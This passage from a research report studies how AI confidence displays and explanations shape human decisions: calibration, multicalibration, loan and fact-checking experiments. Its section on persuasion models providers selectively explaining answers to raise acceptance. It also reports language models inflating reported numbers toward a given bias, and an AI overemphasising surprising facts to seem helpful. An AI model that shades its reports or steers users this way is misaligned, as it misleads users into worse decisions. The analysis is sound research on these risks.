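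These people had become less certain overall but had not learned to tell which cells were hard. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The experiment is a reason to consider a cautious display for training, but it did not test which display leads to better decisions while people have the AI's help.

### When higher confidence should mean less trust

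Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study how a doctor should combine an AI's confidence with her own private sense of how sure she is. They make the plausible assumption that people use a *monotone* policy, meaning that if a doctor follows the AI at some pair of confidence levels, she also follows it when the AI is more confident or she is less sure of her own answer. They prove that in infinitely many situations every monotone policy falls short of the best one, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

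For example, suppose the AI displays 80% on the clear scans and 30% on the blurred ones, as before. On clear scans, the doctor is sure of her answer mainly when she recognises a harmless skin fold that the AI mistakes for a nodule. On blurred scans, she is sure mainly when she has mistaken the blur itself for a nodule. The table gives the number of scans on which the AI is right.

| Doctor | AI displays 80% | AI displays 30% |
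|---|---|---|
| Unsure of her answer | 44 of 50 (88%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Sure of her answer | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The AI's confidence is calibrated, since the AI is right on 48 of 60 scans in the first column and 12 of 40 in the second. The doctor's confidence is also meaningful, because the AI is right 62.5% of the time when she is unsure and 50% when she is sure.

When she is unsure, she should follow the AI when it displays 80% confidence and overrule it when it displays 30%. When she is sure, she should do the opposite. This policy gets 80 scans right. The best monotone policy is to follow the AI only when it displays 80% and she is unsure, which gets 78 right. Using the AI's confidence alone gets 76 right.

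The display is calibrated on average over the doctor's levels of confidence but not within each level. A better model would not necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even if the AI displays the true probability given all its information, because the doctor's confidence also reflects things the AI can't see. Peng and colleagues' theorem about combining two calibrated probabilities relies on the same difference between average and within-level calibration, but it concerns fixed rules that must work in every situation. Here the doctor still falls short of the best possible decisions even if she picks the best monotone policy for her own situation.

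Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if her policy is monotone. This standard differs from that of the ideal Bayesian agent, who would know the figures in the table and get 80 right. Their theorem shows that the best policy is so counterintuitive that people are unlikely to find it, not that it is impossible to follow.

### Aligning the AI's confidence with the person's

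Their remedy is to require *alignment* between the two kinds of confidence. Let *b* be the AI's confidence that it is right, and *h* the doctor's confidence that the AI is right, which is higher when she is less sure of her own answer. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(AI right | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(AI right | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

If neither the doctor's nor the AI's confidence in the AI's answer goes down, the chance that the answer is right must not go down. In the example, this chance falls from 60% to 40% when the doctor is sure and the displayed confidence rises from 30% to 80%. It falls from 60% to 20% when the displayed confidence stays at 30% and the doctor goes from sure to unsure.

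Under perfect alignment, some monotone policy is optimal. The doctor needs only one threshold for the AI's confidence at each level of her own, perhaps 40% when she is unsure and 70% when she is sure. If violations of alignment are no larger than α, the best monotone policy loses at most 2.5α points per scan with the payoffs used here. With violations of two percentage points, it could lose up to 5 correct answers per hundred disputes. This bound can be very loose. In the example, the largest violation is 40 percentage points, so the bound allows a loss of all 100 answers, but the actual loss is 2.

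An aligned display can still be uninformative. If the AI displayed 60% on every scan, it would be perfectly aligned with the doctor, because her own confidence is meaningful. But she could get at most 60 scans right, compared with 78 using the misaligned display. Alignment guarantees only that a monotone policy can use whatever information the two confidence values contain.

One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which researchers originally developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. It requires a forecast to be calibrated within each of several groups. Here the groups are the person's levels of confidence. The procedure is simple:

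1. Collect past cases with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the true outcome.
2. Separate the cases by the person's confidence.
3. Within each of these groups, sort the cases by the AI's confidence and divide them into bins of equal size.
4. In new cases, display the observed frequency for the matching bin instead of the AI's original confidence.

For the scans, the new display would show 88% or 20% when the doctor is unsure, and 40% or 60% when she is sure. She could follow the AI whenever the number is above 50% and get 80 right. The display is aligned because each number equals the true frequency at every level of her confidence, so a higher number always means a higher chance that the AI is right. If the numbers are off by at most α/2, two of them can be out of order by at most α.

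The doctor has to state her confidence before she sees the display, and the correction would be less accurate if her reports varied from day to day. Using more confidence levels also requires more past cases. Once the display is multicalibrated, her stated confidence adds no information to the displayed number. Software could apply the 50% rule without her, unless she knows something that her stated confidence doesn't capture. Multicalibration therefore solves the problem by having software combine the two sources of evidence, which she found difficult.

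As a first check, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed data on 471 of the 1,088 people in the four advice tasks that Guo and colleagues also used. People raised their confidence more when the AI's was higher, whether or not this was justified. Alignment was best in the city-recognition task, the only task where people with advice outperformed the AI alone. It was worst in the census task, with violations of up to 30 percentage points. This might help explain why Guo and colleagues found more improvement on the cities task than on the census task, even though the cities task had lower complementary value. But the tasks also differed in many other ways.

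### A card game

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment in an experiment. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card picked at random from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident they were that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence that it was red and could revise their guess. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

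The researchers recruited 703 people, of whom 302 provided data only for the multicalibration procedure. They split the other 401 into four groups. Three groups had the same calibrated AI, and the researchers varied its alignment by changing which cards participants saw. The fourth group had a multicalibrated AI and saw cards chosen the same way as those for the least aligned group.

| Cards shown | Participants | Largest alignment violation |
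|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 99 | 0.06 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 100 | 0.10 |
| Biased toward the AI's confidence | 102 | 0.20 |
| Biased toward the AI's confidence, AI multicalibrated | 100 | 0.12 |

The main measure was how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When participants' first guess did not match, those in the two best-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. When their first guess did match, they kept it one or two points less often.

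The theorem does not explain this large 15-point difference, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the best monotone policy scored almost the same in every group. A more likely cause is how they chose the cards. Suppose a pile is 55% red and the AI's confidence in red is 46%. Cards biased toward the AI's figure will often be mostly black, so the participant and the AI both favour the wrong colour and the AI can't correct her. When cards biased away from the AI's figure mislead a participant, the AI usually favours the right colour. The groups therefore differed in how often people and the AI made the same mistakes, which would affect the results regardless of alignment.

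The fourth group is a fairer comparison for the least aligned group because both groups' cards were chosen in the same way. Multicalibration improved the final guesses by about two percentage points, whether or not the first guess had matched. There was strong evidence that it helped participants keep a good first guess, but only weak evidence that it helped them correct a bad one. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the multicalibrated display also contained information from the participant's own stated confidence.

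The experiment supports the assumption that people use monotone policies. On average, participants were more likely to guess red when either their own confidence or the AI's was higher. But their private evidence consisted of 21 cards that the researchers had chosen, and their confidence closely followed the share of red cards among them. A radiologist's confidence comes from training and experience, which researchers cannot control in this way. It remains unclear how badly AI systems are misaligned with experts in practice, and whether correcting this would improve experts' decisions by more than a couple of points.

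Alignment might also matter more over a longer period than 24 rounds. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, point out that alignment makes the best policy easier to learn. With four levels of human confidence and ten levels of AI confidence, someone who can assume alignment needs to learn only four thresholds, instead of what to do in each of 40 combinations. They simulated learners with and without this assumption on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Although alignment was never perfect, the learner that assumed it lost fewer points while learning in every case except the badly misaligned census task. The simulated learners were told the right answer after every decision, whereas a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never learn whether she was right.

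## When the designer wants a particular decision

So far this report has assumed that the designer of an explanation wants the same thing as the user, a correct decision. But a company that sells an AI assistant may earn more when users accept the assistant's answers, whether or not they are right. Such a company can influence even a perfectly Bayesian user without lying to her.

### Persuading a rational user

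*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who wants a receiver to take a particular action. The sender commits in advance to a *disclosure policy*, a rule for which information the receiver sees in each case. The receiver knows the policy, sees the resulting signal, updates her beliefs correctly and does what is best for her. The paper's example is a prosecutor who decides which tests to run and must report the results to a judge, and the same numbers can be used for an AI assistant.

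Suppose the assistant is right in 30 of every 100 hard cases, the same rate as on the disputed blurred scans. The user scores one point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so she accepts if an answer is at least 50% likely to be right. The provider earns a fee whenever she accepts. It knows which answers are right and can attach a convincing explanation to any answer.

If the provider explains none of the answers or all of them, she learns nothing about which are right, so she rejects every answer. The provider's best policy is to explain all 30 right answers and 30 of the 70 wrong ones. An explained answer is then right half the time, which is just enough for her to accept it.

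| Answers explained | Accepted | Accepted and right | User's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or all | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| All right ones and 3/7 of the wrong ones | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Right ones only | 30 | 30 | 100 |

The user does learn something from the provider's favourite policy, since an answer without an explanation is certainly wrong. But she would have rejected those 40 answers anyway, and on the 60 explained ones she gets 30 right whether she accepts or rejects. The value of information is therefore zero. (The model assumes that she accepts when she is indifferent. If the provider explained 29 wrong answers instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to accept, and acceptance would be 59%.)

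More generally, suppose a share *p* of answers is right, and the user accepts an answer only when they believe the probability that it is right is at least *t*, where *t* is above *p*. The highest possible acceptance rate is then *p*/*t*. A user who required a probability of at least 85% would accept at most 35% of the answers.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't do better with any other form of communication, as long as the receiver is rational. So if users in this example accepted more than 60% of the answers, or made fewer than 70 correct decisions, researchers could conclude that the users had misread the explanations or were mistaken about the policy or the AI's accuracy.

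### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best policy with a graph. The horizontal axis is the user's belief that an answer is right, and the vertical axis is the provider's expected payoff at that belief. In the example, the graph is flat at 0 for beliefs below 50% and flat at 1 from 50% up.

A disclosure policy splits the prior of 30% into several beliefs that average 30%. If there are two, we can mark their points on the graph and join them with a straight line. The provider's average payoff is the height of this line at 30%. Since the provider can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, the best policy is the one whose line is highest at 30%.

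The *concave envelope* shows the greatest height the provider can reach from each prior. It looks like a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here the string rises in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the edge of the step at 50%, then runs flat along the top. Its height above 30% is 0.6, which is the 60% acceptance rate. The straight piece touches the graph at 0% and 50%, so these are the beliefs the provider should produce. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

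share of wrong answers explained = P(wrong | explained) × P(explained) / P(wrong) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7

The same method works when users differ. Suppose half of them accept at 50% and half only at 75%, and the provider can't tell them apart. The graph now has two steps, up to 0.5 at 50% and up to 1 at 75%. The tight string runs from the bottom left corner to the edge of the second step, and its height at 30% is 0.4. The provider should therefore explain the 30 right answers and only 10 wrong ones. Because the provider now also aims to persuade the more demanding users, the less demanding ones make 90 correct decisions instead of 70.

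### When the goals agree

Suppose the provider cares only about whether the user decides correctly. If the user believes an answer is right with probability *μ*, she is correct with probability *μ* if she accepts it and 1 − *μ* if she rejects it. She picks the option with the higher probability, so the graph of her chance of being correct against *μ* is a V with a height of 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. A string pulled tight over this V is flat at 1, and the provider reaches that height by fully revealing whether the answer is right.

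In any decision problem, more information can't lower a rational user's payoff on average. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the user's beliefs, so the expected payoff from choosing the best action is convex in those beliefs. A provider who shares the user's goal therefore has no reason to withhold information that is free to send and read. If withholding helps, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as the effort of reading or a bias in how people interpret what they see.

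The provider does not have to share the goal completely. Suppose it earns one point for each acceptance but loses *c* points whenever the user accepts a wrong answer, perhaps because it has to pay compensation. If *c* is above 1, it has a net loss on every wrong answer it explains, so it should explain only the right ones.

### What calibration does and does not prevent

Requiring calibrated confidence values would not stop the provider in the example. The provider could drop the explanations and display 50% on the 60 cases it had explained and 0% on the other 40. These values are perfectly calibrated, but the user still gains nothing.

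If the rule tolerates small errors, she can end up worse off. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a designer with a budget of calibration error, measured as the average absolute gap between the displayed probability and the true frequency. The user takes the displayed number at face value. With a budget of five percentage points, the provider could display 50% on 70 cases, of which 30 (43%) are right, and 0% on the rest. She would accept those 70 answers and make 60 correct decisions, ten fewer than if she rejected everything. For each percentage point of permitted error, the provider gains two acceptances and she makes two fewer correct decisions.

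Feng and Tang's main result describes the best predictor for any designer whose payoff depends only on the displayed number. This predictor is overconfident at the high end, underconfident at the low end and perfectly calibrated in between, though only the overconfident part appears in this example. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding it. They note that real neural networks often show a similar pattern. A network can be overconfident when nobody benefits from it, however, so the pattern is not evidence of manipulation.

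Bayesian persuasion also assumes that sender and receiver know the same prior, which is unrealistic when every case is a different image or text. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, replace this assumption with a condition on the predictions. A predictor *f* is *decision-calibrated* if, among the cases where its predictions lead the user to choose a given action, the average prediction equals the average outcome:

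E[*Y* − *f*(*X*) | best response to *f*(*X*) is *a*] = 0 for every action *a*

Here *X* stands for the case features and *Y* for the outcome. If an AI displays 70% confidence on half of the answers a user accepts and 90% on the other half, and 80% of the answers in each half are right, its confidence is decision-calibrated but not calibrated.

A user who acts on decision-calibrated predictions has no *swap regret*, meaning that she could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. This protects her from being misled but does not ensure that she learns anything useful. The overconfident display leaves her with swap regret, because she would have made ten more correct decisions by rejecting every answer she accepted. The calibrated display of 50% and 0% leaves her with none, even though she would have made 30 more correct decisions with full disclosure.

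Tang and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that learns a nearly optimal predictor for the sender from past cases. The number of cases it needs does not depend on the number of possible feature values. With one receiver, the sender does about as well as a sender who knows the full distribution and chooses from the same class of predictors. A provider therefore doesn't need to know the prior to persuade effectively.

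### Simple disclosure policies

A sender's best policy can be too strange to announce. *Explainable Information Design* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school whose students' averages are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A top company hires students if their expected average is at least 80, and a second company hires them if it is at least 40. The school gets 1 point for each student at the top company and 0.9 for each at the second. Its best policy is to give an A to both everyone above 77.5 and everyone below 2.5, and a B to the rest, which earns an average of 0.925 points per student.

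Chen and colleagues call a policy explainable if it cuts the range into consecutive intervals and reveals only which interval a case falls in. "Explainable" here describes the disclosure policy, not an AI model. Giving an A to everyone from 80 up and a B to everyone else earns the school 0.92, almost as much as the best unrestricted policy. In the worst case, the best explainable policy keeps half of what the best unrestricted policy earns. If all states are equally likely, it keeps at least two thirds. When the state has *m* dimensions and the policy divides it into convex regions, it keeps at least 1/(*m* + 1). Finding the best explainable policy is NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can find one that keeps at least half.

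These figures measure the sender's loss, and a simple policy may be no better for the user. Suppose the provider doesn't know which answers are right, but the AI has an internal confidence that is calibrated and spread evenly between 0% and 60%. If the provider displayed this confidence, the user would accept only the answers above 50%, which are a sixth of the total. If it displayed "recommended" on every answer above 40%, the recommended answers would be right 50% of the time on average, and she would accept all of them, a third of the total. This policy is as simple as possible and is also the best one for the provider, but the user again gains nothing over rejecting everything. A simple policy does give an auditor a rule that can be checked.

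### Do explanations fit the model?

To persuade an ideal agent, the provider needs to know something the agent can't work out, such as the AI's internal confidence or the contents of documents the agent hasn't seen. A real user could also be persuaded by an explanation computed from case features she can already see.

The model also requires the provider to commit to an explanation policy, which benefits the provider in the example. If the provider could decide case by case, it would explain every wrong answer, and a rational user would ignore explanations. Partial commitment may be enough. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who can influence the report with some probability. Suppose the provider overrides its policy in a random share of cases and explains every answer in them. If the share is at most 3/7, the provider can compensate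 by committing to explain fewer wrong answers in the other cases, and acceptance stays at 60%. If the share is larger, explained answers are right less than half the time, and acceptance drops to zero.

A software rule that treats every case alike resembles a commitment, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the provider follows it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) points out that a provider can choose the explanation algorithm and its parameters, and so has enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can contest. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to verify how explanations were computed while keeping the model secret. The provider cryptographically commits to one model, then supplies a proof with each explanation that it computed the explanation from that model by the announced method. For neural networks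 explained with LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof doesn't show that the prediction is right or that the method serves the user.

Language models may fit the theory of *cheap talk* better, in which the sender commits to nothing and can send any message without penalty. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) argue that they do, because a model gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. They gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff that was highest if the receiver's estimate was too high by a small amount, the model's bias. In theory, such a sender should reveal only a rough range, and a rougher one as its bias grows. Instead, the models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias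 could subtract it. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring about models that receive a conflicting goal in a prompt, but it is little evidence about a model whose developer has trained it on what users accept.

Users of real systems also rarely know the disclosure policy or the AI's accuracy. Frechette (2017) reported that receivers in laboratory games understood how to react to the policy when they knew it. A user with the wrong prior is much easier to exploit. If she believed the assistant was right in 40% of hard cases instead of 30%, the provider could explain two thirds of the wrong answers. She would then accept 77 of the 100 answers and make only 53 correct decisions. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) shows how a provider could discover such a mistake. Its example is a platform that charges for each token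 (a small piece of text) and therefore always benefits when the user continues. The platform can narrow down her prior by watching what she does over many interactions, even if she sometimes acts against her beliefs to mislead it. Publishing the AI's track record would remove this opportunity if users believed it.

The user is best protected when she can check the answer. If nobody can construct a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, as with a path drawn through a maze, the provider can explain only the right ones. Checking also helps when it takes some effort. Suppose she can find out for certain whether an answer is right, but loses 0.1 points each time she checks. She will then accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. The provider's best policy is to explain the 30 right answers and about 3 wrong ones, and she makes about 97 correct decisions without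 checking anything. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) ranks Bayesian persuasion as more trustworthy than verifiable disclosure because the sender is committed. The example suggests the opposite order for a provider with its own agenda, since commitment alone did not help the user. Real users may do even worse. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites earlier work in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

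### Models of explanation as persuasion

Few models treat the explanation of an AI's answer as the persuasive signal, but some study related problems. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) is about what a decision-maker should recommend to people who want a better decision from its algorithm. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins show that the conflict of interest need not be deliberate. If developers reward an AI for seeming helpful during the conversation, it may overemphasize surprising facts. In their example, a rational user gains nothing from the AI's advice, even though every statement is accurate.

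*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains the model closest to this case. When a doctor and an AI disagree, either the AI has detected something she overlooked or they interpret the same findings differently. The paper compares an AI that reveals its reasons with one that gives only its recommendation. Suppose the two kinds of disagreement are equally common, and the AI is right in 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second. A doctor who sees the reasons follows the AI only when she has overlooked something, and is right in 70% of disagreements. Without the reasons, she knows only that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, so she always follows it and is right just as often as it is. Hiding the reasons therefore leads her to follow the AI more often, even though her decisions get worse.

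Li and colleagues find that hiding an AI's reasons can improve decisions when the doctor using it cares about her reputation. Highly skilled doctors have good grounds to trust their own interpretation, so less skilled ones may ignore the AI to look skilled. If the AI gives no reasons, even the skilled doctors follow it more often, so following it is no longer embarrassing. This result holds when people and AI mainly overlook findings that are there, but if they mainly see findings that are not there, hiding the reasons makes the AI less persuasive. The model compares only full reasons with none, so it does not show which reasons a self-interested provider would choose to reveal.

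## Choosing what to disclose to imperfect readers

A designer who wants correct decisions should show an ideal reader all the evidence. Real readers give evidence the wrong weight, and a designer who knows this can sometimes help them by showing less.

### How pooling corrects a bias

Suppose the AI can divide the 60 clear scans into two groups. It is right on 90% of the 40 sharpest scans and 60% of the other 20, which are slightly faint, so it still gets 36 + 12 = 48 right. A doctor discounts whatever the AI displays and follows it only when its confidence is at least 70%. She therefore overrules it on the faint scans, even though it is right on 12 of those 20. As a result, she gets 72 scans right instead of 76.

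If the display showed 80% on all 60 clear scans, she would follow the AI on every one of them and get 76 scans right overall. The 80% figure is accurate because it is the AI's success rate on those scans as a group. She would no longer know which scans are faint, but she had been using that information badly.

The same display would work badly for a more stubborn doctor who follows the AI only at 85% or above. She would overrule it on every scan and get 40 right. For her, the designer can pool the 40 sharp scans with only 8 of the faint ones, which keeps the average at 85%.

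| AI's displayed confidence | Ideal agent | Doctor who needs 70% | Doctor who needs 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on sharp, 60% on faint, 30% on blurred scans | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| 80% on sharp and faint, 30% on blurred scans | 76 | 76 | 40 |
| 85% on sharp and 8 faint scans, 37% on the rest | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 |

A self-interested provider uses the same method when it mixes weak answers with strong ones until the user accepts them all. A well-meaning designer can also find the best display by plotting how often the reader is actually right at each displayed probability and taking the concave envelope of that curve.

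*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) describes when pooling can completely remove the harm from a bias. The designer must be able to sort the cases into categories that are both *safe*, meaning the biased reader takes the best action in each, and *lossless*, meaning an ideal reader would lose nothing from the sorting. The categories "clear" and "blurred" meet both conditions for the first doctor. No categories do for the second doctor, because she would have to follow the AI on all 60 clear scans for the display to be lossless, and their average is only 80%. Braghieri also proves that pooling does least to repair a bias in the decisions where information is most valuable to an ideal reader.

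Whether pooling is the right response to a biased reader depends on the bias and the decision. *Inform and persuade* (2026) models a well-meaning expert who advises someone with a bias, and finds that full disclosure is optimal even though better information can do harm. Two experiments on whether to pool support opposite conclusions.

### A single cutoff for loan applications

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, study a loan officer who sees an application and an AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay on time. They allow her to misjudge the evidence in almost any way, as long as a higher estimate never makes her less inclined to approve.

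If the designer knew what a loan officer had concluded from the application, some yes-or-no message would always do better than the exact score. But the designer doesn't know this, and has to pick one cutoff *t* for everyone. Officers then learn only whether the AI's score is above or below *t*. Those who found the application very weak will deny the loan regardless of the message, those who found it very strong will approve it, and the rest will follow the message.

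Raising the cutoff slightly has two effects. It changes the message from yes to no for applicants whose score is right at the cutoff. It also changes what both messages mean, since a yes is now stronger evidence and a no is weaker, so slightly different people will follow them. Let g(*t*, *r*) be the gain from approving instead of denying when the AI's score is *t* and the officer's own evidence is *r*. If the second effect is small, the best cutoff satisfies

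average of g(*t*, *r*) over officers who follow the message = 0

If the followers' evidence is also typical of everyone's, the average can include all officers. The cutoff is then the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would be indifferent between approving and denying. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this the AI-only boundary and prove that the best cutoff gets closer to it as the two conditions come closer to holding.

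In the experiment, participants earned ten cents for approving a loan that was repaid or denying one that wasn't. Approving at score *t* earns 10*t* cents on average and denying earns 10(1 − *t*), so the boundary between denying and approving is 50%. If wrongly approving a loan cost three times as much as wrongly denying one, the boundary would be 75%.

This reasoning gives the best cutoff but does not prove that a cutoff beats the exact score when the officer's own evidence is unknown. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore tested this on 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. After ten practice decisions, they made ten under each of five conditions, in random order. They knew that 66% of applicants repaid on time and could look up how the AI worked and how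 well it performed.

| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| AI's exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Participants scored 4 percentage points higher with the 50% cutoff than with the exact probability, and 6 points higher than with no AI. With the exact probability, they scored 12 points below the 82% an ideal agent would have scored, and the cutoff closed about a third of that gap (the paper's introduction says 40%). They also decided about 7% faster with the cutoff than with the exact probability. The other two cutoffs were no better than no AI, which is good evidence that a simple display is not enough by itself to improve decisions.

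Participants' stated beliefs suggest why the exact probability helped so little. Most acted sensibly on their beliefs, approving a loan when they thought repayment was more than 50% likely, but they gave the AI too little weight when forming those beliefs. Someone with a poor impression of an application might deny it when the AI displayed 55%. A message saying only that the score is above 50% is more likely to change that person's mind, because it also covers applicants at 95% and is therefore stronger evidence than 55%.

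The main result, a 4-point gain, is not very precise. Its standard error is 1.7 points, and it shrinks to 2.9 points (still significant) after adjusting for which applications each person happened to see. The experiment was also unusual in that the AI had all the information in the application, and participants' impressions of the application didn't help predict repayment any further. The ideal agent's 82% is therefore what the AI would have scored alone. A lender free to automate would have had no reason to show anyone a cutoff, but Dreyfuss and Hoong have in mind lenders that keep a person in charge for legal reasons.

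Many participants didn't want the display that worked best. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 chose a yes-or-no message with a cutoff they set themselves, and 35 chose no AI at all. Those who chose the yes-or-no message were willing to give up 3.8 of the ten cents they could earn per case to have it.

### Accuracy as a function of the displayed probability

In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measure a single curve, V(*x*), instead of modeling how people think. V(*x*) is the probability that a person decides correctly when a calibrated AI tells her that the chance of a yes is *x*.

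The key assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the displayed probability *x*. If the AI displays 70%, people must be equally accurate whether all the cases shown that way have a probability of 70% or half have 50% and half have 90%. The expected accuracy of any display is then the average of V(*x*) over the probabilities it shows. A designer who has measured V once, by showing people the exact probabilities, can predict the result of any other display without running another experiment.

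Full disclosure is optimal if V is convex, because splitting a pooled group of cases then never lowers average accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right 64% of the time when the AI displayed 57%, and 79% of the time when it displayed 81%. Showing these separately, equally often, gives an average accuracy of 71.5%. Pooling them would display 69% every time, and people who saw 69% were right about 69% of the time, so pooling would lower accuracy by about 2.5 points.

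The first doctor's curve is not convex. As the displayed confidence rises to just under 70%, her accuracy falls to 30%, because she keeps overruling an AI that is increasingly likely to be right. When the confidence reaches 70%, she starts following the AI and her accuracy jumps to 70%. Pooling helps her by raising the confidence displayed for the faint scans above this threshold. People with different evidence of their own have jumps at different places, so a group's average curve can be smooth and convex even if no individual's curve is.

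The curve also shows when the designer should let the AI decide alone. Someone who always sided with the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, and an ideal agent never does worse. If V(*x*) is lower than this, people are making the AI's answer worse.

### Five policies for checking facts

In the first stage, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database of true and false claims based on Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI alone (73.3%).

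The totals were similar, but the results varied widely with the probability the AI displayed. When it displayed 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they were adding a lot. When it displayed less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by agreeing with it. The curve looked convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96).

The second stage tested five policies on new participants. Two let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people. In the other three, people decided every case.

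| Confident cases | What people see on the cases they decide | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides | Only the average for these cases (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide | Exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide | One of three values (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide | Only the share of true statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

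All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results, and the policies ranked in nearly the predicted order. This was a demanding test because four of the five policies were new. But taken together, the differences between predictions and results are larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01). The largest error was underestimating people who saw only the overall share of true statements. Agarwal and colleagues think these people did better than predicted because statements the AI is sure about also tend to be easier for people, which violates the assumption that only *x* matters.

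When people decided every case, seeing the AI's exact probability made them 3.5 points more accurate. But when the AI decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

The three-value display did as well as the exact probability. The measured curve is close to three straight pieces, and pooling along a straight piece loses nothing. Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2024), in *Coarse Information Design*, show that when the curve is convex and the designer can use only a few messages, it is best to divide the range into intervals, as this display did. So even where coarsening does not improve accuracy, a designer who prefers a simple display may lose very little by using one.

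### Too much faith in one's own evidence

People who underuse an AI may trust it too little or trust themselves too much. Both mistakes lead to the same kind of choices, but they call for different displays. Agarwal and colleagues distinguished the two mistakes by comparing how strongly people's stated probabilities responded to the AI's figure and to their own evidence.

Participants responded to the AI about as much as they should have, but far too strongly to their own evidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. Removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their response to the AI would add only 0.1 points. Making them perfectly Bayesian would add 2.2 points.

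These participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6 in the radiology study's weighted version of Bayes' rule, where both weights should be 1. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and about 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. This is a guess, since there is only one study of each group.

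If it is right, an explanation that makes an AI seem more reliable would address the wrong mistake in fact-checking. Showing people how often their own confident answers have been wrong might work better.

The AI's figures also reduced people's effort. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI showed it as certainly true than when it showed a 50% chance. This could have changed the curve's shape and made hiding some of the AI's confidence the better choice, but the estimated effect on the quality of people's own evidence was small.

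### Repeating the calculation with a newer model

Because V describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate, without recruiting anyone, how a better model would change the best policy. For the better model, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
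| AI decides where it is confident | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people under that policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because they cover a random sample of 5,000 statements. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but would contribute very little. If people had to decide every case, the total would now be more than three points worse than if the AI decided alone.

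These figures may understate the newer model's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors, and in 12 of them the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous. The calculation also assumes that people would be as accurate when shown 50% from the new model as they were when shown 50% from the old one. That seems optimistic, because many of the statements GPT-4o was uncertain about needed only a web search, which people could do. If a model with web search is still uncertain about a statement, people will probably find it hard too.

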